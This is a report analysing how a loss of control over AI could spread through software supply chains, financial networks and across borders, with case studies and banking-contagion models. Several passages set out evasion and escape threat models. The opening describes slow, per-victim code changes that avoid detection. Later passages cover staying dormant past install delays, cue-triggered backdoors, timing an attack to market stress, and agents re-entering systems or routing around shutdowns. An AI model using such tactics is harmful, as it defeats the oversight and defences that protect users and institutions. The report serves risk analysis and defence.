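Speed would also help the defenders, because hundreds of strange releases in one morning are easy to spot. To avoid detection, a system would do better to change a few packages slowly, so SolarWinds, which went undetected for nine months, may be a better guide than ChainDrop. The system could also write different code for each package, so that security companies could not identify victims by searching for identical files, as they did with ChainDrop.

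AI also writes much of the code that other people install. Daniotti and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) estimated that it wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers contributed to GitHub at the end of 2024. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the share is almost certainly higher now. There seems to be no comparable figure for packages on npm or PyPI, but AI agents already create some of the new repositories on Hugging Face. Attackers use AI too, and *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Amazon's view that generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like.

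An AI coding model could spread a fault without any break-in. If a popular model inserted security flaws in response to a cue, as those in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments did, the flaws could enter thousands of packages through ordinary, approved work. That code would remain in place after the model was withdrawn. Two companies that shared no packages could also have the same weakness because both had used the model.

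### Do delays, signatures and inventories help?

Waiting a few days before installing a new version gives others time to find a problem, and would have avoided many of the recent attacks. When attackers took over 18 widely used packages in September 2025, Aikido detected the change within five minutes and made it public within the hour (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Scanners also flagged ChainDrop's packages within minutes. These scanners examine new releases without waiting for a victim to report a problem, so delaying installation can work even if every user does it.

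Tanaka and colleagues found that only 135 (9%) of 1,462 popular open-source projects that already used Dependabot had voluntarily adopted a waiting period for updates by the end of April 2026. Most of those chose seven days. The study did not measure whether the delay prevented attacks. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot's ordinary updates. Updates that fix known security flaws still go out at once, because waiting would leave users exposed.

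A delay of three or seven days would not have helped against SolarWinds or the XZ Utils attack. Known threats also sometimes escape detection. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a version of Shai-Hulud that researchers had already documented reappeared in four npm releases in September 2026, after 111 days. An AI system that knew about the waiting period could keep its code inactive until the period ended.

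Customers can't always delay updates. Some of CrowdStrike's customers had set its software to stay a version behind, but the setting did not cover the kind of file that caused the crash. Security software needs frequent updates to recognise new attacks, so its makers have a good reason to send them quickly.

Digital signatures prove who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. They help detect fakes, but the SolarWinds updates carried the company's valid signature because the intruders had got into the system that built them. Some npm packages also carry *provenance*, a signed record of the source code and build system used to make them. The TanStack attack in May produced the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance, according to Unit 42, and ChainDrop's first 11 packages had it too. Likhith notes that provenance shows which code went into a package, but not whether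 anyone had permission to put it there. An AI agent that misused its legitimate access to a publisher's build system would also leave a valid record.

A related safeguard, *trusted publishing*, lets an approved build system release packages without a long-lived password that someone could steal. But a flaw in it left more than 1,500 packages open to takeover by anyone who claimed an abandoned project name, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). GitHub now cancels unconfirmed publishing arrangements after 48 hours.

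GitHub also lets publishers require a person's approval before each release. That helps only if the intruder can't give the approval, and in the LiteLLM attack the hackers used stolen credentials to submit and approve the malicious versions. Version 12 of npm may do more, because it stops packages from running their own programs during installation unless the user allows it. Databricks found that 78% of hijacked versions had added or changed such programs, compared with 4% of the packages that attackers had created themselves. The change should therefore block the usual route for hijacked versions, at least until attackers find another.

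A *software inventory* lists the components in a product. It does not prevent faults, but it lets a company quickly find out whether it uses a bad package, which can save a lot of work. After a serious flaw was discovered in December 2021 in Log4j, a component of a great many programs, one US government department spent 33,000 hours responding, according to a federal review the following year, and much of the difficulty across the industry was in finding where Log4j was used. But inventories usually describe finished products, so a package that ran once on a programmer's laptop and never became part of a product would not appear in one, even though it could have stolen every password on the machine.

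### Withdrawing a component and cleaning up after it

Withdrawing a package from a registry prevents new installations from there, but copies may remain in companies' private stores, and withdrawal doesn't undo what the package has already done on a machine. Trent (2026), in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*, therefore advises companies to treat every machine that installed a malicious package as breached. In one 2026 campaign affecting 323 packages, the malicious code stole credentials even when the user cancelled the installation partway through.

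Cleaning such a machine properly means rebuilding it, replacing every password and key that it held, and looking for signs that someone has already used them. A company that publishes packages must also check them. In ChainDrop, the worm left behind a program that reacted when its victim cancelled a stolen credential, so Likhith advised removing that program first. In June 2026, GitHub introduced a way for companies to cancel all of a user's GitHub credentials at once. This should shorten the work, but it doesn't cover keys to other services or recover data that the thief has already copied.

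One company can withdraw a package, but every affected organisation has to clean its own systems, and some will not know they need to. A small firm may have installed keyv through three layers of other packages and missed the security news. There is no central record of who ran the bad version, and a registry's download count does not identify them.

A worm does roughly the same thing everywhere, so the first company to analyse it can tell the others what to look for. Likhith's analysis and instructions came out on the day of the attack. An AI system could do something different on each machine, and every victim would then need its own investigation. It might also still be active during the cleanup, as OpenAI found when its agents got back into Artifactory.

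## How would the losses spread through the financial system?

If a shipping firm's AI agents empty its accounts, the bank that lent to it loses money, and so may that bank's own lenders. Such losses usually stop after a step or two because lenders can absorb some bad debt, but occasionally the losses reach firms that had no dealings with the first one. No loss of control over AI has yet set off such a chain, so the evidence comes from software errors, thefts, ordinary market falls and models of banking.

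### Five routes

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct claims | A failed firm does not repay its lenders | The crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the lender BlockFi followed 17 days later |
| Shared holdings | A firm in trouble sells quickly, and prices fall for everyone who owns the same assets | Banks raced to sell the shares behind the investment firm Archegos in 2021 |
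| Similar trading systems | Many programs react to the same signal | The flash crash of 6 May 2010 |
| Payments and services | One firm cannot send money or provide a service, so others cannot pay | Google's London power failure disrupted several banks in October 2026 |
| Confidence | People withdraw money from firms that may be sound | Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023, and Signature Bank failed three days later |

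Direct claims and payments follow contracts, so a supervisor with enough data could map them in advance. The other three routes can connect firms that have never dealt with each other.

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI might worsen such problems. It was written for a scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole. The report matches features of AI with five sources of systemic risk, which largely overlap with these routes. In the researchers' judgement, difficulty in monitoring AI worsens all five, and loss of control, which they treat as a future possibility, worsens four. They do not rate how strong each effect would be. They also link loss of control to AI becoming self-aware, although none of the 2026 incidents depended on that.

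In a summary, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) explain that firms that lose control of their AI could end up with the same exposures as each other without any person knowing.

### When one unpaid loan sinks a lender

How far do unpaid debts travel? Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, built a model in which every bank has assets of 100. It has lent 80 to outsiders, for example as mortgages, and 20 in equal parts to *j* other banks. Its *capital*, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, is 4. If one of the borrowing banks fails and repays nothing, the lender loses 20/*j*. That sinks it if

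**20 / j > 4**

A bank with four borrowers loses 5 and fails, which passes losses on to its own lenders. A bank with six borrowers loses 3.3 and survives, so the losses spread no further. With five borrowers, the loss exactly equals the bank's capital.

Whether the failures keep spreading depends on a number much like the one epidemiologists use:

**new failures per failure = lenders per bank × share of those lenders that one default would sink**

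Suppose banks lend to one another at random, each has three lenders on average, and a lender with four borrowers or fewer fails when one of them does. About 65% of the lenders that a failure hits are this vulnerable, so each failure causes about 3 × 0.65 = 1.9 more. With an average of eight lenders, only about 4% are this vulnerable, and each failure causes about 0.3 more. With an average of half a lender, each failure causes about 0.5 more, because failed banks have so few lenders.

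Gai and Kapadia simulated 1,000 banks, made one fail at random, and repeated this 1,000 times for each level of connection. They defined contagion as the failure of more than 5% of the banks. It occurred in about 80% of runs when banks had three or four links on average. When the average was above eight, contagion occurred in at most five of the 1,000 runs at each level, but every bank failed whenever it did.

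The formula misses those rare collapses because it assumes that each lender has at most one failed borrower. The bank with six borrowers survives one default but loses 6.7 and fails if two of them default. In this model, a bank fails whenever more than a fifth of its borrowers do, however many it has, so having more borrowers protects it from a single failure but not from widespread failures.

Bank failures spread differently from disease. A person's chance of catching a cold from one colleague does not normally depend on the health of the others, and more contacts only add risk. For a bank, more borrowers add risk but also make the loss from any one default smaller, so contagion becomes rarer as links increase. Gai and Kapadia cite research that found about 15 links per bank in real systems. At that level, collapse is very unlikely but could bring down the whole system. They conclude that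 surviving past shocks is a poor guide to surviving the next one.

The model's banks are identical and passive, and nobody rescues them. When Gai and Kapadia let lenders recover part of their money, contagion became less likely, but the pattern remained. More capital helps a great deal. By the same formula, a bank with capital of 8 would survive one default even with only three borrowers.

Forced sales can spread the losses further. Gai and Kapadia assume that failed banks sell their outside loans, and that the price falls by 10% if they sell a tenth of all such loans. If they sell 2.5%, the price falls by 2.6%, every other bank's outside loans lose about 2.1 in value, and its capital drops from 4 to 1.9. One default would then be enough to make a bank with as many as ten borrowers fail. If failed banks sold about 5%, the fall in price would eliminate every bank's capital, including that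 of banks that had lent nothing to the failed ones.

### Why wide links absorb small losses and pass on large ones

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that the size of the first loss decides whether wide links help or harm. In their model, each of *n* banks earns *a* and must first pay *v* to depositors, workers and the taxman. The amount left over, *a* − *v*, can absorb other banks' losses. If one bank suffers a loss, the critical size is

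**critical loss = n × (a − v)**

In this example, 20 banks each have 1 to spare, so the critical loss is 20, and the loans between them are large enough to carry the whole loss. The table shows how many banks fail, including the one that suffers the initial loss.

| Who lends to whom | Loss of 15 | Loss of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends to all the others | 1 | 20 |
| Each bank lends only to the next, in a ring | 14 | 20 |
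| Two separate groups of 10, each fully linked inside | 10 | 10 |

After a loss of 15, the first bank uses its own 1 and leaves 14 unpaid. If all 19 other banks share that, each loses about 0.74 and survives. In the ring, one bank takes the whole 14, absorbs 1 and passes 13 to the next bank, which does the same, and so on. After a loss of 25, the fully linked banks lose about 1.26 each, more than the 1 each can absorb, so they all fail.

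Wide links let every bank's spare money absorb the loss, but once that money runs out, they spread the loss to every bank. With two separate groups, more of the loss falls on the first group's depositors and other outside creditors, which saves the other ten banks. Haldane, of the Bank of England, had earlier described such systems as robust yet fragile, and Acemoglu and colleagues proved a version of his conjecture.

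A shared AI fault could make the flip happen at a smaller loss. If a bad model update cost each of the 20 banks 0.5, the critical loss would halve to 10. A loss of 15 at one bank, previously harmless to the others, would then bring down the whole fully linked system, even if the update had nothing to do with that loss.

### Two trading accidents

Knight Capital, an American firm that traded shares on behalf of other brokers, came close to losing control of its software in the sense used here, although no AI was involved. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm (2013), staff installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth ran old code that kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. Engineers then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which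 caused the old code to run there too.

In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million. The trades disturbed the market, and 37 stocks moved by more than 10%. But a group of investors put $400 million into the firm within a week, and the people on the other side of the trades got their money. A rival bought Knight the following year.

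The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began when a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, according to a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (2010). As the company intended, the program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and took no account of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

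The futures fell by about 5% within minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. Many firms that traded automatically then stopped because prices were moving so strangely, and some shares had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before, some at one cent and some at $100,000. A five-second automatic pause in the futures market stopped the slide there, and most prices had recovered within about half an hour of the program's start.

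Knight suffered the larger loss, but its trouble mostly stayed in one firm because others had no reason to copy its orders. Most of its loss was somebody else's gain, and the rescue kept it from defaulting. In the flash crash, other programs responded to the falling price itself, so the trouble spread without anyone defaulting. The crash also did less lasting damage. Cecchetti and colleagues note that flash crashes have so far had limited effects, but they worry that AI could bring the same speed to other parts of finance.

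An uncontrolled trading agent could cause either kind of accident, depending on how other firms' systems interpret its trades. In the London School of Economics lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) argues that institutions using the same few models will tend to see the same risk at once and sell together, leaving nobody to buy. Their systems don't need to exchange messages, because each can infer the others' sales from the price. Some writers expect AI to make markets more efficient, but Cecchetti and colleagues reply that this would require perfect markets.

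Danielsson adds that the departments managing banks' cash are already among the banks' largest users of AI. In a shock, each system must decide whether to hold or sell. It may buy and steady the market if it judges the shock to be mild, but it does best to sell first if it expects others to sell. When Archegos collapsed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

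### The same accident on a bad day

Danielsson argues that a cyberattack becomes systemic only in a "double coincidence", when it hits a financial system already under stress. If a bank cannot send payments for a few hours on a calm day, it has a computer problem. Had this happened on 1 October 2008, two weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, other banks might have taken the missing payments as a sign that the bank was bankrupt. They would have held on to their own cash, and more payments would have failed. The bank's managers and the authorities would already have been busy with the wider crisis.

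Stopping the payment system itself could do more harm, because central banks use it to get emergency money to the banks that need it.

This argument explains why so many costly outages and attacks have not brought down the financial system. It also implies that rating an incident by its size alone is a mistake. But Danielsson's own examples qualify the argument, because an attacker can create the stress. A convincing fake report that a bank is failing could start a run before anyone checked it, and the main attack could follow.

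A loss of control is more likely to coincide with financial stress if the AI system has a reason to choose its timing. An agent that empties accounts by mistake will do so on a random day, most likely a calm one. A system trying to cause damage or keep the authorities busy could watch for the signs of stress that Danielsson lists, such as a rise in the price banks pay to borrow, and act when they appear.

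### How much money depends on AI firms

AI companies are now so large that losses could start with the failure of one of them. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing on 2 November 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that pace, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing or raising money.

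Spending commitments are not debts and fall due over years, but other companies count on that income and may have borrowed against it. If Anthropic had to withdraw all its models after a loss of control, it would lose about $185 million in revenue a day, or some $5.5 billion a month. A short withdrawal would mainly hurt the company and its customers, but a long one could leave cloud providers and data-centre owners with buildings they had financed and no tenant able to pay.

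The biggest borrowers are the *hyperscalers*, technology firms that run very large data centres. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports Bank of England estimates that their AI-related bonds will exceed $305 billion this year, more than double last year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

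An "off-balance-sheet" obligation does not appear as ordinary debt in a company's accounts. In October 2025, for example, Meta put a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana into a joint company 80% owned by funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta rents the site and has guaranteed part of its value. An investor who looked only at Meta's reported debt would miss much of what it might have to pay.

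Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it on the chip maker's products, the chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion without any money from outside customers. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such deals make the real demand for AI hard to judge.

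Who holds the debt matters as much as its size. Danielsson argues that losses on shares, or on debt held by pension funds and insurers, mostly stay with the investors. Losses at banks are more dangerous because they disrupt lending and payments. The ECB does not consider euro area banks materially exposed to a fall in the prices of AI-related assets, but these banks have strong links with investment funds and other non-banks, some of which are more vulnerable.

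### What the market falls of late 2026 showed

A fall in share prices in the autumn of 2026 partly tested these links, though no AI system was out of control. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data-centre construction. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Morningstar reported that the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November.

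The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 found that some weaknesses amplified price moves within markets but that spillovers between markets were limited. Morningstar adds that some hedge funds, which trade with a lot of borrowed money, made the falls worse by cutting their borrowing. The Bank of England warned that in a more severe shock, investors who lost money on shares might also have to sell government bonds.

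In a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November, Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank, wrote that the hyperscalers' euro bonds had raised the companies' own borrowing costs but had no significant effect on those of EU governments. She expected the hyperscalers' borrowing in euros to grow substantially.

The models imply that this calm could mean the system had plenty of capital, the shock was too small for wide links to start spreading losses, or both. The falls mainly hit shareholders, who don't owe anyone money when their shares drop unless they borrowed to buy them. Nobody has tested what would happen if a large AI firm stopped paying its suppliers.

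A Bank of England report describes AI financing as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, which makes stress in one area more likely to reach another. It also cites recent incidents as evidence that AI agents are hard to control, individually and in groups, and says that cyber and operational risks have become a more prominent threat to financial stability. An AI failure could therefore disrupt banks' operations and reduce the value of AI firms' debts at the same time.

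### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. People directed the attack, so it was not a loss of control over AI.

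There is little sign that losses from the theft spread far. The amount stolen was nearly 14 times Knight's loss, but less than 0.2% of what the Nasdaq companies lost in that week of November. Binance was still operating well enough in November to produce its own account of the attack. Reuters did not list the theft among the main causes of the fall on 5 November, and the Bank of England's finding of limited spillovers covers the weeks after it.

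That evidence is indirect, because there seems to be no published estimate of what Binance's lenders, customers and trading partners lost, and crypto exchanges disclose much less than banks do. A crypto firm's failure can spread directly to those with claims on it. When FTX failed, its customers and lenders could not get their money back, and BlockFi, which had both lent to FTX's sister company and relied on FTX for credit, failed too. An exchange that can cover a theft itself stops losses from spreading this way, as Bybit did in February 2025 after losing about $1.5 billion. To do so, Bybit needed emergency loans from other firms and new deposits, which it got because lenders and depositors still trusted it.

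### Cutting a financial link can spread the damage

Some of these routes can be shut off quickly. An exchange can halt trading in seconds and later cancel trades made at absurd prices, as American exchanges did after the flash crash. Knight had no quick way to stop its own orders, and 45 minutes of trading ruined it.

Debts and deposits are different, because cutting these links often spreads the trouble. A bank protects itself from a doubtful borrower by refusing new loans and demanding its money back. If every lender does that at once, even a sound borrower may fail. The authorities therefore usually lend freely rather than cut institutions off. In March 2023, three days after the $42 billion run on Silicon Valley Bank, American regulators guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank and offered other banks emergency loans.

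Three days may be too slow in future. Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, and points out that a system which expects no timely help has more reason to run. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend stronger circuit breakers and a review of how much capital and ready cash banks must hold. These measures would help whatever caused the first loss, but they wouldn't show whether a firm that had lost control of its AI could still pay its lenders. Until that was known, the safest choice for each lender would be to pull out.

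Unpaid debts remain after the panic ends, and settling them can take far longer than stopping the AI system that caused them. The liquidation of Lehman's American brokerage business took 14 years.

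## Do national borders slow the spread?

National borders slow an AI problem that depends on continued traffic across them, because a government or a provider can interrupt that traffic. They do much less to stop a file, which needs to cross only once. The evidence comes from bans on access, privacy rulings and a wartime internet shutdown, none of which was a response to a loss of control over AI.

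### A stream or a file

When a company uses a hosted model in another country, its requests cross the border and the answers come back, often within seconds. The provider may also keep some of the company's data, such as conversation logs. If the company uses an agent that runs abroad, the agent can read and change things on the company's computers. Model files cross a border when someone in another country downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one.

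| What crosses | What a cut stops | What the cut leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | All further answers | Answers that people have saved, perhaps as training data |
| Stored data | Further transfers | Copies abroad, until their holder deletes them |
| An agent's remote access | Further actions by the agent | Changes it has made and passwords it has copied |
| Model files | New downloads | Working copies that need no connection |

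Suppose a government blocks 99% of all attempts to cross its border. A business that sends 1,000 requests a day to a foreign model would get about ten answers and would probably give up. But if 500 people each try once to download a model's files, the chance that at least one succeeds is

**1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993, or more than 99%.**

Once one person in a country has the files, everyone else there can copy them. In practice, download attempts are not independent, since whatever blocks one tends to block similar ones, but determined people also try more than once.

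### Claude in a country where Anthropic does not sell it

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using Claude anyway to train their own models, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

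The developers reached Claude through proxy services, which hold accounts outside China and resell access to them. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Blocking the developers would mean shutting down a market that has many other customers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes suppliers who provide foreign phone numbers, local payment and fake identity documents. When a check must be done in person, agents recruit people in low-income countries to pass it. Students, professors and hobbyists also buy access, at discounts of up to 70–90% off the official price. Proxy services can charge so little partly because some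 sell their customers' conversations to AI developers.

The traffic grew after February. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Alibaba alone made more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, and when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. In a June letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic had counted 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, so at least 122 million came after 5 June or were missing from the earlier count. Part of the growth since February may reflect better detection, but the regional ban and the account closures did not stop the campaigns.

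Chinese developers obtained some of Claude's output without querying it. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to stop than direct attacks.

According to Anthropic's September account, Moonshot also passed its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A fault in Claude during that time would have reached people who did not know they were using it. Customers' data also crossed the border, including surveillance footage from Chengdu that a user with likely links to the Chinese military had given to Kimi.

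### What reduced the extraction

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by 90–99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this data is the model's written reasoning, which is especially useful for training. The figure does not show a similar drop in the requests distillers send or the answers they receive.

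Most of Anthropic's new defences limit what an account can extract, wherever its owner is. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, explains that new accounts can no longer edit the text before Claude's reasoning, a common way to extract that reasoning. A filter blocks other attempts, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. The company says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing this traffic.

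A student model can still learn a lot from summaries of the reasoning. In Anthropic's own tests, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning solved 80.4% of a set of programming problems, and one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. A student model can also pick up faults from answers, mainly ones visible in the text.

Text from Chinese models also reaches American ones. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and that Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent. Since Moonshot had trained on output from American models, a trait could in principle have passed from an American model to a Chinese one and back, though nobody has shown that this happened.

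### What the accused side and the critics say

The main official reply, from China's Ministry of Commerce, concerns a later accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* rejects the accusation as lacking "any actual evidence" and adds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment in June. They quoted a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation common practice and accused Anthropic of protecting a monopoly.

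LawAI, a legal research group, distinguishes ordinary distillation from mass access through fake accounts, and the ministry's reply deals mostly with ordinary distillation. American critics have other doubts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books and had announced no lawsuits against the three developers.

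In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert questions how much the campaigns mattered. He calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150–400 billion tokens, which he thinks was enough to improve their models meaningfully but not crucial to their abilities. He wrote this before Anthropic reported Alibaba's much larger campaign.

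In September three American security agencies backed the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes automatic switching to another route when a provider blocks one. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period. R1, one of the models DeepSeek supposedly trained this way, was released even earlier, in January 2025. The mistake weakens the account of DeepSeek more than the general finding, which agrees with Anthropic's records.

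### Who can order data to stop

Laws on data transfers give governments another way to cut a link. These laws mostly protect personal or sensitive information and were not designed to contain an AI system.

| Rules | Who can order a stop | How fast | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | National regulators, while the EU's top court can strike down a whole transfer agreement | Days in an emergency, years in a contested case | Consent, contracts, legal claims |
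| China's data export rules | The Cyberspace Administration | By written notice, once it finds a breach | Small volumes, online shopping, travel bookings, staff records |
| US rule on bulk sensitive data | The Justice Department | The ban applies without a separate order | Small volumes, personal messages, many financial and telecoms services |

Under EU law, a company may send personal data to a country whose protections the European Commission has approved. For other countries, it normally needs safeguards such as standard contract clauses. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained in 2013 about Facebook's transfers to the United States. The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the transatlantic agreement then in force, in October 2015, and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. Both rulings took effect at once.

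Companies kept transferring data by switching to standard contract clauses, which the court allowed with conditions, and regulators held off enforcement for some months after the first ruling. In May 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion and gave it about five months to suspend its transfers. Before that deadline, and ten years after the complaint, the Commission approved a third transatlantic agreement, so Meta never had to stop.

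Remote access from another country can also count as a data transfer. In May 2025 the Irish data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could open European users' data. TikTok had told the inquiry that it stored none of this data in China, then discovered that it had stored some there. A company that does not know where its data is cannot reliably cut off data flows between countries.

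Regulators can act much faster against a single service. On 30 January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator told DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, two days after asking the company for information. In March 2023 the same regulator acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing blocks increased. A national block on a hosted model can therefore take effect overnight, but users can start getting around it within the same week.

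China requires a security assessment before a company exports personal data on more than a million people or "important data", meaning data that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. The Cyberspace Administration normally has 45 working days to decide. In March 2024 it exempted many routine transfers, including ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year. By March 2025 it had completed 298 assessments and refused 7 of the 44 that involved important data.

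The American rule, in effect since April 2025, bars companies from selling large amounts of sensitive data, such as health records on more than 10,000 Americans, to buyers in or linked to six countries, including China, Russia and Iran. It allows some contracts with suppliers and employees there if the company follows security requirements. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much these data flows fell.

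Laws that restrict sending data abroad would do little against a runaway agent, because its commands usually contain no protected data and the laws mostly don't cover model weights. They do push companies to record what they send abroad and to whom, and in an emergency those records could show which links to cut.

### Iran's 88 days

Iran's government made a much blunter internet cut in 2026. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) describes an 88-day blackout, which *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) dates from 28 February to 26 May. *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that traffic stayed below 1% of earlier levels, then reached 40% of its 2026 high on the last day.

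Small messages, such as Bitcoin transactions, still got through. Bitcoin activity in Iran fell to roughly 20% of its usual level near the start of the shutdown but recovered to more than 75% by the end. The data cannot show who made the transactions or whether ordinary households could reach their money. Some transactions may have come from institutions that the government kept online, or from people with Starlink terminals, which connect to the internet by satellite.

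A Bitcoin transaction takes only a few hundred bytes, and so could a short command to an AI agent. A compressed model of about 14 gigabytes would take only 19 minutes to send over a 100-megabit-per-second satellite link. An internet shutdown like Iran's would end almost all ordinary use of a foreign-hosted model, but it could not reliably isolate a system that had accomplices or had found a satellite terminal.

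The cost of Iran's 88-day shutdown is hard to establish. During a shorter shutdown in January 2026, the communications minister put the loss at about $35 million a day, which would come to about $3 billion for the longer one. But the longer shutdown happened in wartime, when much business would have suffered anyway, so its daily loss may have been higher or lower.

In September a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Gruetzemacher expects the same step, from cutting networks to cutting power, in the worst losses of control.

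Restoring the connection did not return everything to normal either. Habibinia (2026), in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, reported a month later that speeds had fallen further and that Instagram and TikTok remained hard to reach even with a VPN, a tool that disguises where a user is connecting from. By September, according to the news site Vesti.az, Iran's first vice-president was arguing that filtering had weakened the state's control over security because so many people used such tools to get around it.

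### Would a national cloud contain the problem?

Some governments want their countries' data kept on local servers, in clouds run by local companies. The best argument for this as a containment measure is that the cloud's owner is subject to local courts and can cut off a foreign AI agent's access without waiting for a company abroad. A local cloud could also keep hospitals and tax offices running if a foreign provider failed or its government ordered it to stop service.

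Domestically run cloud services often still depend on foreign technology. In France, Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud software, and S3NS, which belongs to Thales, offers Google's. A faulty update from Microsoft or Google could reach these services through ordinary maintenance. Local operators can test updates before installing them, but Google's own region-by-region rollout did not reveal the fault that brought down its cloud in 2025.

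If a hospital runs a foreign open-weight model on a national cloud, its patients' data stays in the country, but any fault in the model's weights has already entered it. Ten countries with separate clouds resemble the ten sealed compartments in Nagaraj and Lee's calculation, but if all ten install the same model, they all start with any fault it has.

Separation can also delay detection. A provider that sees complaints from 50 countries may notice a rare fault that looks like an isolated mishap in each one. If each country's logs stay within its borders, someone has to compare them to find the fault, and the rules that restrict sharing the data may slow the comparison.

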